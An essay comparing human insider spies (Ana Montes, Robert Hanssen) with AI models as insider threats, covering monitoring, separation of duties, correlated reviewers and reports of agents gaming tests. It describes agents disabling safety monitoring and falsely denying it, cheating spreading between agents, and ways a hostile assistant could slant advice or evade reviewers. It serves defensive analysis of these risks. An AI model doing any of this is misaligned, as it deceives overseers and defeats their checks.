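Intelligence agencies had to deal with advisers who might be disloyal long before AI. Ana Montes, the leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for 16 years. During that time, officials and commanders used her assessments of the Cuban government. Security rules limited how she could steal secrets but had little effect on what she could tell her readers.

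### The career of Ana Montes

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes her career. In 1984 she was a Justice Department paralegal and graduate student, angry about US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. That December she agreed over dinner in New York to work with Cuban intelligence. She secretly traveled to Cuba in March 1985 and joined the DIA that September. She worked first on Central America and took over the Cuba portfolio in February 1993.

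Her superiors gave her the difficult assignments and excellent appraisals. She received the DIA's Meritorious Civilian Service Award in 1990. George Tenet, then the deputy head of US intelligence, later presented her with a National Intelligence Certificate of Distinction, partly for bringing together the analysts who worked on Cuba.

Her advice mattered most in a crisis. On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group. Montes spent about two weeks at the Pentagon as a Cuba expert for the Joint Staff task force handling the incident.

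A coworker reported Montes to DIA security that April. He had noticed, among other things, that she had arranged a meeting between US officials and a private delegation just back from Cuba. The meeting took place the day before the attack. After the attack, a representative of the delegation's organisers told the press that the United States shared the blame. A DIA special agent interviewed Montes in November. Other witnesses confirmed her account, and the agent could not substantiate the suspicion.

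The FBI was meanwhile looking for an unidentified Cuban spy. One key lead was a trip to the US naval base at Guantánamo. In October 2000, DIA agents showed the FBI that Montes fitted the profile, and the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001. One counterintelligence official told reviewers from the Office of Inspector General that they had caught her only because they "got lucky". The Office concluded that she had kept spying for years because agencies were reluctant to share information.

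### Leaks and slanted assessments

Montes's leaks are well documented. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage and described her methods in a long series of debriefings. Michelle Van Cleave, who headed US counterintelligence when officials completed the damage assessment, testified at a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing that Montes had compromised virtually everything the United States knew about Cuba (*Cuba's Global Network of Terrorism, Intelligence, and Warfare*, 2012). According to *The Condor Years*, damage assessments found that Montes exposed at least four US agents in Cuba.

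Some accusations about her leaks are less certain. Kilroy, a former Army intelligence officer, says many believe she gave Cuba information about a base in El Salvador that guerrillas attacked weeks after her visit, though she never admitted it.

Accounts differ on how far Montes slanted her assessments. The Washington Times (2003) reported that investigators were checking every product she had helped to write, and that officials had long described DIA analysis as biased towards presenting Cuba as harmless. Van Cleave testified that Montes influenced estimates through conversations with colleagues. Montes told debriefers that she tried hard not to say or write anything the available intelligence didn't support. Doing so would have helped a spy avoid suspicion, but an honest analyst would do the same.

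The argument centres on a 1998 assessment by the US intelligence agencies, which found that Cuba posed little threat. Calzon, who directed the Center for a Free Cuba, a Washington advocacy group, wrote that the conclusion came from a report by Montes. A former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in the Miami Herald that she routinely received falsely reassuring reports produced under Montes's influence. But Fulton Armstrong, a former senior CIA analyst on Cuba, says in OnCubaNews' *Heroes, moles and villains. On the case of Ana Belén Montes* (2023) that Montes wrote a draft, that others completely rewrote it, and that all fifteen intelligence agencies approved the new version.

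Both sides have an interest in their version, since Calzon opposed the Cuban government and Armstrong was defending the work of agencies he had served. Even a complete record of the drafts might not settle the matter, because colleagues could have rewritten every sentence and kept a conclusion that Montes had persuaded them of in conversation.

A leak is easier to establish than a slanted assessment because it is an event. A confession, a decoded message or an agent's arrest can help show whether a spy gave that agent's name to Cuba. To establish that an assessment was slanted, an investigator has to compare it with what the same analyst would have written if she had been loyal, and no such document exists. Montes sincerely believed that Cuba was no threat, and her colleagues knew her opinions and did not find them extreme. A loyal analyst with the same opinions might have written the same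 assessment, and it might also have been true.

An analyst's assessment is therefore a poor clue for finding a spy in the first place. If four out of five loyal analysts and every Cuban spy would have called Cuba a minor military threat, that conclusion multiplies the odds that its author is a spy by only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Evidence that the author secretly met Cuban intelligence officers every two or three weeks would raise the odds far more, because loyal analysts almost never do this.

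### Measures before and during trust

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), by a personnel security specialist and an AI researcher, divides protection against insiders into three parts. Pre-trust measures, such as checking a candidate's identity and history, come before an organisation grants access. In-trust measures, such as monitoring and confidential reporting channels, continue for as long as the person has access. Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support both.

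The DIA had measures of each kind, and Montes got past them all. It hired her after an interview and partial record checks, without the polygraph test or psychological assessment that the CIA and the National Security Agency used. A fuller background investigation in 1986 raised doubts about her trustworthiness, but officials could not agree whether this was a security or personnel matter, and nobody took formal action. In 1991 she admitted giving false information when she applied. Reviewers noted that she tended to "twist the truth", but renewed her access because the deception was six years old. She also passed a polygraph test while spying.

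The measures did change how she spied. Guards searched bags at random, so she never took documents out of the building. She memorised what she read and wrote it down at home. Because she believed the DIA could trace her computer use, she searched only for subjects she could explain as part of her job. This probably reduced how much material reached Cuba, but it did not make her assessments of Cuba more reliable, because writing them was part of her job.

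The *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, a widely used handbook from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, advises organisations to identify their most important assets, watch for worrying behaviour from hiring onwards, and give people only the access they need. It also advises them to divide sensitive tasks between people, learn what normal computer activity looks like so that unusual activity stands out, and close accounts promptly when someone leaves. Most of this advice concerns theft, fraud and sabotage. If an analyst used her own account during office hours to write a misleading report on her own subject, her computer activity would look normal.

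Nobody knows how well many of these measures work even against theft. Martin, a former head of the UK government's centre for protective security, acknowledges with Mercer that many established practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". Good evidence is hard to get because the most successful insiders never appear in the data, and the insiders who do appear may have been unusually careless.

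The Office of Inspector General recommended that the DIA give polygraph tests to all applicants for jobs with access to top-secret material. It cited an earlier review of four other spies, which found that none of them would have applied for a job that required the test. This suggests that testing deters some spies, but it doesn't show how many apply anyway and pass, or how many honest applicants fail.

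### Separation of duties and the two-person rule

Separation of duties divides a sensitive operation into steps and gives them to different people. It doesn't depend on judging anyone's character. An employee who can both register suppliers and approve invoices can invent a supplier and pay it. If purchasing controls the supplier register and the manager approves invoices, the employee has to find an accomplice or deceive somebody.

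The two-person rule is stricter and requires two authorised people to carry out a single step together. Armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. A company might use it for large payments by requiring both the manager and the finance director to approve them.

With both rules in place, the company's payments might work as follows.

| Step | Who is responsible | What the assistant supplies |
|---|---|---|
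| Adding a supplier | Purchasing officer | A background report on the supplier |
| Confirming delivery | Warehouse clerk | Nothing |
| Approving the invoice | Manager | A recommendation |
| Second approval above 10,000 euros | Finance director | The same recommendation |

The assistant can't perform any of these steps, but it can influence three of them. A dishonest employee would have to recruit accomplices, any of whom might refuse or report the plan, whereas the assistant only has to mislead honest people who then do their jobs. The warehouse clerk's decision is the only one in the table that the assistant can't affect, because the clerk counts boxes without consulting it. That check isn't available for a disputed consultancy bill, since no goods were delivered.

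How much a second approval adds depends on whether the two approvers make the same mistakes. If each of them misses a share *m* of false invoices, and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the best screen still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests. If two approvers each miss that share (*m* = 0.25) and their mistakes are unrelated, about 6 percent of unsafe requests would get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, about 16 percent would. If the finance director believes the assistant whenever the manager does, the full 25 percent get past both, and the second signature adds nothing. The second signature could even do harm if each approver checks less carefully because the other will also sign.

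To benefit from having two approvers, the company has to separate what they read as well as what they do. The finance director could examine the contract and the correspondence and decide what the company owes before seeing the recommendation. That takes much longer than adding a signature, so the company would probably do it only for its largest bills.

The same reasoning applies to the 1998 assessment of Cuba. If Armstrong is right that fifteen agencies approved the rewritten text, Montes could not have issued it alone. But their approval was a strong check only if their analysts had formed their own views of Cuba. If some of them deferred to Montes as the DIA's leading expert, or had absorbed her views in conversation, as Van Cleave suggests, then fewer than fifteen agencies checked the text independently.

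### Positive deterrence

Monitoring and the threat of punishment are meant to make betrayal difficult and risky. Supporters of positive deterrence argue that organisations should also give employees reasons not to want to betray them, through fair treatment, valued work and help with problems. They warn that heavy surveillance can backfire, because employees who feel distrusted lose goodwill, and resentment is one motive for insider attacks.

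*The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Software Engineering Institute, 2016) reports a survey of organisations with insider-threat programmes. Those whose practices suggested more support for employees tended to report fewer insider incidents.

The survey is weak evidence that support prevents incidents, because it was small and measured only a correlation. An organisation that has just suffered a theft may become stricter and less pleasant to work for, in which case the incident caused the lack of support. Well-run organisations may be better at both looking after staff and controlling access. An organisation that trusts its employees may also look less hard for wrongdoing and so find less. A stronger study would introduce supportive practices in randomly chosen departments and follow them for years, but serious incidents are so rare that it would need very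 many departments.

Positive deterrence would probably not have stopped Montes. She described her working conditions as superb, said the DIA treated her well, and found her awards somewhat embarrassing given what she was doing. Unlike Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent whom Moscow paid more than $600,000, she spied out of conviction and said she would have refused payment. Kind treatment may keep an employee from becoming resentful, but it does little to deter someone who arrives already committed to another cause.

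### Measures that transfer poorly to an AI

An AI model can become an insider threat before a company installs it, if training gives it misaligned goals, or afterwards, if an attacker hijacks it. According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders turn against their organisation after joining, unlike Montes, who arrived already hostile. Nobody has enough cases to say which pattern will be more common among AI models.

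**Background checks** have only loose equivalents for an AI model, which has no criminal record, debts or former employers. Martin and Mercer suggest using the developer's documentation as a kind of CV, along with benchmark results and information about the training data. These can show what a model is able to do and where it came from. They are weaker evidence of its intentions, since the developer writes the documentation and a misaligned model can do well on a benchmark.

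A check on a model can also go out of date when the developer replaces that version with another, because the company may then have a different adviser under the same name. Martin and Mercer warn that new risks can develop if an upgrade gets less scrutiny than the original. Checks on people don't go out of date in this way. Montes was the same person in 1991 as in 1986, however little her reviewers understood her.

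**Loyalty** is even harder to carry over. Martin and Mercer speculate that some models might become more trustworthy if told that they are happy employees who love their jobs and are loyal to their employer. This is easy to test, and the instruction may well change what a model writes. But that change would be evidence only that the model responds to instructions, the same tendency an attacker exploits by planting instructions in an invoice.

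**Fear of punishment** would not obviously deter an AI. Montes risked prison and was sentenced to 25 years. A company can stop using a model, but a model with no preference about being used has nothing to fear. A model that wants to stay in use has a reason to behave well, but an equally good reason to hide anything that might get it replaced. Martin and Mercer instead try to deter people, by persuading outsiders that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public.

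**Colleagues who report suspicions** are also harder to replace than they look. The coworker who reported Montes had noticed that she opposed US policy, and had heard that she became agitated after a phone call and left the Pentagon early during the crisis. An assistant has no phone calls or working hours to observe, but the manager can still report odd recommendations, so the company needs somebody to receive and compare these reports.

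### Measures that transfer well

**Access limits** work at least as well on software as on people. Montes could remember whatever she had read, even after moving to another subject. A company can give the assistant the documents for a single dispute, then use a copy with no memory of that dispute for the next one. Organisations still have to guard against privilege creep, the gradual build-up of access. Martin and Mercer point out that an AI might speed this up by telling a manager that it can't do its job without more access.

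**Logging** can be far more complete for an AI assistant than for a human employee. A company can store every document the assistant received and every word it wrote, whereas no camera could record what Montes memorised or said to colleagues over 16 years. If the assistant read forty delivery reports and mentioned only the three that recorded late deliveries, an auditor can find the thirty-seven it omitted. Someone still has to check the logs and judge whether the omission was misleading.

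**Dividing duties** works well for controlling an assistant's actions, since an assistant without access to the bank can't release a payment. When the assistant gives advice, the company also has to divide the sources of information, as in the finance director example.

### Tests that no employee could undergo

For an investigator, the greatest advantage of an AI insider is that it can face the same decision again. A company can take a disputed bill, change only the supplier's name, and ask a fresh copy of the assistant for a recommendation each time. Investigators could not run a similar test on Montes, because it would have meant sending her back to 1998 with the same intelligence reports about a country she didn't care about.

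If the assistant recommended payment in 90 of 100 runs for one supplier and in 70 of 100 for another, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The company would then have direct evidence that the name affected the advice, from a kind of comparison that investigators of a human analyst never get. It would still have to find out whether the assistant favoured the first supplier, knew of a real reason to distrust the second, or had some other reason.

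Replaying a case finds only the influences that somebody thinks to test. Changing the supplier's name will not reveal that the assistant slants its advice when a bill mentions a particular court, or that it has a bias affecting all suppliers equally. A model that detects that the repeated bills are a test may also answer them honestly. Martin and Mercer note that language models can at least be tested repeatedly without tiring, so a company can run thousands of variations overnight.

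Researchers can also look inside a model. Martin and Mercer describe mathematical probes that locate where a model represents particular things. A probe might one day show that the assistant had represented an invoice as false while recommending payment. The nearest human equivalent is the polygraph, which Montes passed. It records bodily reactions such as breathing and sweating. Probes measure something much closer to the model's reasoning, but none is yet reliable enough to clear a model by itself.

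### A proposal to treat AI models as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the US government's existing rules for human insiders to AI. The June memorandum comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It reports that AI models now run on classified military networks and that the military's GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. Most existing rules define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so they may not cover a model with the same access as a cleared employee.

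Pistillo and colleagues recommend that agencies, at a minimum, test each model adversarially in the setting where they plan to use it, monitor it continuously so that they can report and block misaligned actions, and add controls that prevent harm if testing and monitoring fail. They also want a programme that specifies which behaviour disqualifies a model and how an agency withdraws the model's access.

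This is a sensible way to close the gap in the rules, and it avoids relying on the measures that transfer worst. But the memorandum overstates the similarity when it calls the risks from models and from people "functionally indistinguishable". Unlike a human insider, who is one person, a flawed model may have the same flaw in every copy. The same bad advice could therefore reach many offices at once, although an office that discovers the flaw can also warn all the others. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in artificial tests won't necessarily do so in use.

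The proposal also shares the main weakness of the human rules, which is that they don't protect against misleading advice. Pistillo and colleagues note that agencies use AI for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but the harms they list are leaks, accidental disclosures, sabotage and theft. They cite Montes as an example of an insider with access to secrets, but don't mention her assessments. A monitor that blocks forbidden actions would not stop a model from writing a misleading assessment based on documents it was allowed to read.

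An agency could extend the proposal to advice by keeping the exact documents behind each important assessment. It could then give a sample of them to analysts who had not seen the model's conclusions and ask them to write their own. It could also rerun the model with the countries' names changed, wherever the documents still made sense. A difference between the versions would show the agency which conclusions depended on who or what had written them, but it would not prove betrayal, because honest analysts also disagree.

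## Reports on its own conduct and second opinions

A company that uses an AI assistant also needs to know what the assistant did last week, whether it is safe to keep using, and what further access it needs. The assistant can answer these questions in seconds, but an honest assistant and a compromised one would both report that nothing is wrong. If both would always report this, the answer doesn't change the odds that the assistant is honest. An admission of wrongdoing is much better evidence, because a hostile assistant rarely has a reason to make one. So the company should still ask, and act on whatever the assistant admits.

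According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine tasks and that one of them had falsely denied it.

### The FBI's search for Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001, worked for the FBI while it was trying to find him. From 1987 to 1990 he was a supervisor in its Soviet Analytical Unit. The unit provided analysis to senior FBI management, according to Pluta, the agent in charge of the case against him (*Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*).

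According to a popular account, the FBI asked Hanssen in 1987 to find out who had betrayed its Soviet sources, which meant searching for himself. The public summary of the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) mentions no such assignment, although the full report is classified. But it shows that he followed the search closely and passed on what he learned. He gave the KGB an FBI report on possible Soviet spies inside American agencies. He broke off contact with the KGB in December 1991, when he knew the FBI and CIA were starting a new search. In 1999 he came across the investigation then under way in the FBI's computer system, and within a day he had the name of the CIA officer the FBI suspected.

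The FBI also accepted Hanssen's explanations of his own conduct. In the early 1990s he broke into his colleagues' computer files, grew nervous, and reported the break-in to management as a demonstration of poor security. Nobody questioned this explanation. Later, FBI computer specialists found that he had tried to install a password-breaking program. He told the security manager that he needed it to connect a colour printer, and he suffered no consequences.

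The FBI had better evidence available in its computer system, which could record who searched for what. Hanssen had repeatedly searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. But the FBI reviewed these records only after someone had alleged wrongdoing. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have marked him as someone worth investigating. The FBI finally identified him in late 2000 from a KGB file it had bought, which he had no way to alter. The file came with a recording of his voice and a bag bearing his fingerprints.

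The Inspector General recommended audits to detect employees who use FBI computers to find out whether they are under investigation. He also recommended written rules for removing possible suspects from a case.

### Records from outside the component

The record of an AI assistant's conduct must likewise come from something the assistant doesn't control. In the payments example, the bank's statement shows which payments went out, the mail server shows which messages the assistant sent, and the document store shows which files it opened. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit these records, switch them off, or read the company's investigations of it. Somebody also has to read the records regularly, even when nobody suspects a problem.

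OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* gives developers similar advice. When the monitoring stops an agent, it advises them to keep the records of the agent's tool calls and have the user compare its actions with the intended work. An alert may arrive after a harmful action is complete, and the monitoring can miss things, so OpenAI also recommends human approval for consequential actions.

Outside records can also help a company judge an assistant's requests for access. If the assistant says it can't do its job without the personnel files, the company can count how many of last month's invoices it failed to process because it lacked them. If it failed on three out of 400, an employee could look up the missing facts by hand. Since a hostile assistant might fail on purpose to strengthen its case, somebody should first try to process those three invoices with the documents the assistant already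 had.

The company has to use tests and the developer's evidence to judge whether the assistant is safe, because no log can show that. The assistant shouldn't choose the tests, and it shouldn't summarise the results either, because a summary of 200 pages can easily omit the one page that matters.

### Splitting the roles between models

A company could use one model to advise and another to act. The adviser then has no access to the bank, and it gains less by recommending wider access, because that access would go to the other model. But the adviser keeps all its influence over the manager. If the acting model treats the adviser's text as instructions, the adviser influences that model too.

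A second model could review the first one's advice. As with two human approvers, the benefit depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10 percent of bad recommendations, 1 percent get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, and nearly 10 percent do when they miss mostly the same ones.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help. Suppose every model of that kind would miss the same 80 out of 1,000 bad recommendations, and each reviewer misses another 20 at random. One reviewer misses 100, two together miss about 80, and ten together still miss 80.

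The manager can test for this problem by planting 200 bad recommendations and counting how many both reviewers miss. If each reviewer misses 20 and their failures are unrelated, about two of the misses should be the same. If 15 are the same, the second reviewer is adding very little. The reviewers' overall rate of agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, because two good reviewers also agree most of the time. Planting bad recommendations measures honest error, and it could miss a hostile reviewer that behaves well until the stakes are high.

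### Why copies make poor second witnesses

If two unrelated models each have a 10 percent chance of being hostile, the chance that both are hostile is 1 percent. If the second model is a copy of the first, the chance is 10 percent. Given the same bill, the copies would probably reach the same conclusion about whether to lie, even without communicating. Telling one copy to be sceptical changes what it looks for, but doesn't give it new knowledge and may not change its goals.

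Models from different developers are less alike, but they often learn from much of the same text and go through similar kinds of training, so a forged delivery note that fools one may well fool the other. An instruction planted in an invoice may also hijack both models if both read it.

A copy of a model can still review that model's work well when the fault is easy to see. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an AI reviewer checked code from agents running on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and approved only 1 of 172 pieces of code that contained cheating. However, the cheating was visible in the code, and the agents had no hidden plan that the reviewer might have shared.

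### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's main finding is that AI agents pick up cheating from one another. The 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents and six frontier models, though most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

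Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. A further experiment showed that the cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. After the first round, agents' behavior depended heavily on what they saw in the record.

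| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that the AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat and the same warning | 20% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But the reviewer that caught nearly every cheat clearly didn't stop the cheating, because other agents could still read the rejected code in the record.

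Vaid offers two explanations. The word "accepted" may work as permission, or the cheat may show agents a method that passes when every honest solution fails. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. Vaid puts more weight on the experiments that changed only the label, because a model's written reasoning, like any report it gives on its own conduct, can omit the real causes of its behaviour.

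Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on new work in the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. Yet none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated on the next problem.

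All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents shared exploits on a message board, may be a real case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others. It adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged bad behaviour more than it caused it.

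Something similar could happen with advice. If a shared record shows that the manager once approved an invoice with no delivery note, later models may treat missing notes as acceptable. A company can reduce this risk by giving the reviewer the original documents in a fresh conversation and withholding the first model's recommendation until the reviewer has reached its own. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

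### Two experts with known biases

Reviewers can also fail because they want the same thing. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the truth, the second hears what the first said, and each wants a somewhat higher or lower decision than the decision maker does.

If two experts are biased in the same direction, a decision maker never gains by consulting both instead of only the less biased one. Suppose a disputed bill is really worth 60,000 euros and both experts favour the consultants. If the first expert suggests 80,000, the second has little reason to bring the figure all the way back to 60,000.

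If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps. An expert who wants a low payment has a reason to expose the inflated figure, and the first expert, expecting this, has less reason to inflate it. One statement from each doesn't reveal everything, but Krishna and Morgan show that a further round of rebuttal can.

Telling one copy of a model to argue for paying the consultants and another to argue against it may not give them opposite biases, because both may still have the same hidden goal. If that goal favours the consultants, the copy arguing against payment can deliberately argue badly. Employees' interests are sometimes more reliably opposed. A finance director whose bonus depends on keeping costs down and a project manager who wants to hire the consultants again would each have a real reason to look for flaws in the other's case.

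### Checking advice against a personal AI

Many people now get a second opinion from their own chatbot. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyses what happens when the first adviser can predict the chatbot's answer, for instance by asking the same chatbot. In the paper's model, a person consults the personal AI with probability *p* and averages the recommendations, giving more weight to sources that seem more precise. The adviser knows *p* and the weights, and has a target for the final decision that may differ from the truth.

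The adviser's best response is to push its recommendation away from the chatbot's. Suppose the assistant wants the company to settle the disputed bill at 60,000 euros, and the manager's chatbot estimates 40,000. The manager has no prior opinion and gives both sources equal weight. The formula then gives these results.

| How often the manager checks | Assistant recommends | Manager's figure without checking | Manager's figure after checking |
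|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60,000 | 60,000 | – |
| Half the time | 64,000 | 64,000 | 52,000 |
| Always | 80,000 | – | 60,000 |

A manager who always checks ends up at the average of 80,000 and 40,000, which is 60,000, exactly the assistant's target. Checking only some of the time makes that target harder to hit, because the same recommendation has to work whether or not the manager checks. In this example, the assistant's expected squared miss is largest when the manager checks two times in three. Even then, the manager loses out on the occasions without a check, when the inflated figure is accepted unadjusted.

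If 60,000 is the correct figure, an honest adviser would also exaggerate, to protect the manager from the chatbot's mistake. Either way, the recommendation no longer matches what the adviser believes.

Liu and Sinchaisri present a theory with no data on real advisers. It assumes that people take both recommendations at face value, but a manager who saw a recommendation of 80,000 beside an estimate of 40,000 might well investigate. The manager can make the second opinion harder for the assistant to anticipate by choosing among several models at random, or by giving the second model a document the assistant has never seen.

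### What independence costs

Supporters of second opinions can reply that reviewers needn't be copies of the same model, and that different models, human specialists and data on outcomes can each restore some independence.

Vaid's results give some support to using different models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, while a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent. A team with both models would at least have had one agent that objected. But a company can't assume that one developer's models will always be the honest ones. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

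A second developer also has to see the company's documents, and a second reviewer raises more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 percent of 400 sound invoices a month, one reviewer flags 20 of them, and two reviewers whose errors are independent flag 39. If the manager spends ten minutes checking each flagged invoice, the second reviewer adds about three hours of work a month.

Human specialists have a different education from any model and something to lose if they lie. Their fees are usually worth paying for large decisions. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant is hostile and lies about the disputed bill, the lie would cost 50,000 euros, and a lawyer would catch it four times in five. The lawyer's review is then worth 4,000 euros on average, probably more than the fee. For a 500-euro invoice, the review would be worth less than the fee for an hour's work.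 The lawyer's opinion is also worth much less if the lawyer gets it by asking the same model.

Specialists depend on the access they receive. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI had set the terms, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the review covered only about a week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Access was also a problem in the Hanssen case, where the FBI didn't tell the Justice Department about weaknesses in its evidence against the CIA officer, so the department's lawyers couldn't judge the case properly.

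Outcome data are the most independent of the three, because a late delivery or a supplier's complaint doesn't come from any adviser. The company can also check some answers directly. But outcomes are known only after the decision, and the disputed consultancy bill will never have one. For that bill, the company has to pay for a specialist who hasn't seen the assistant's recommendation.
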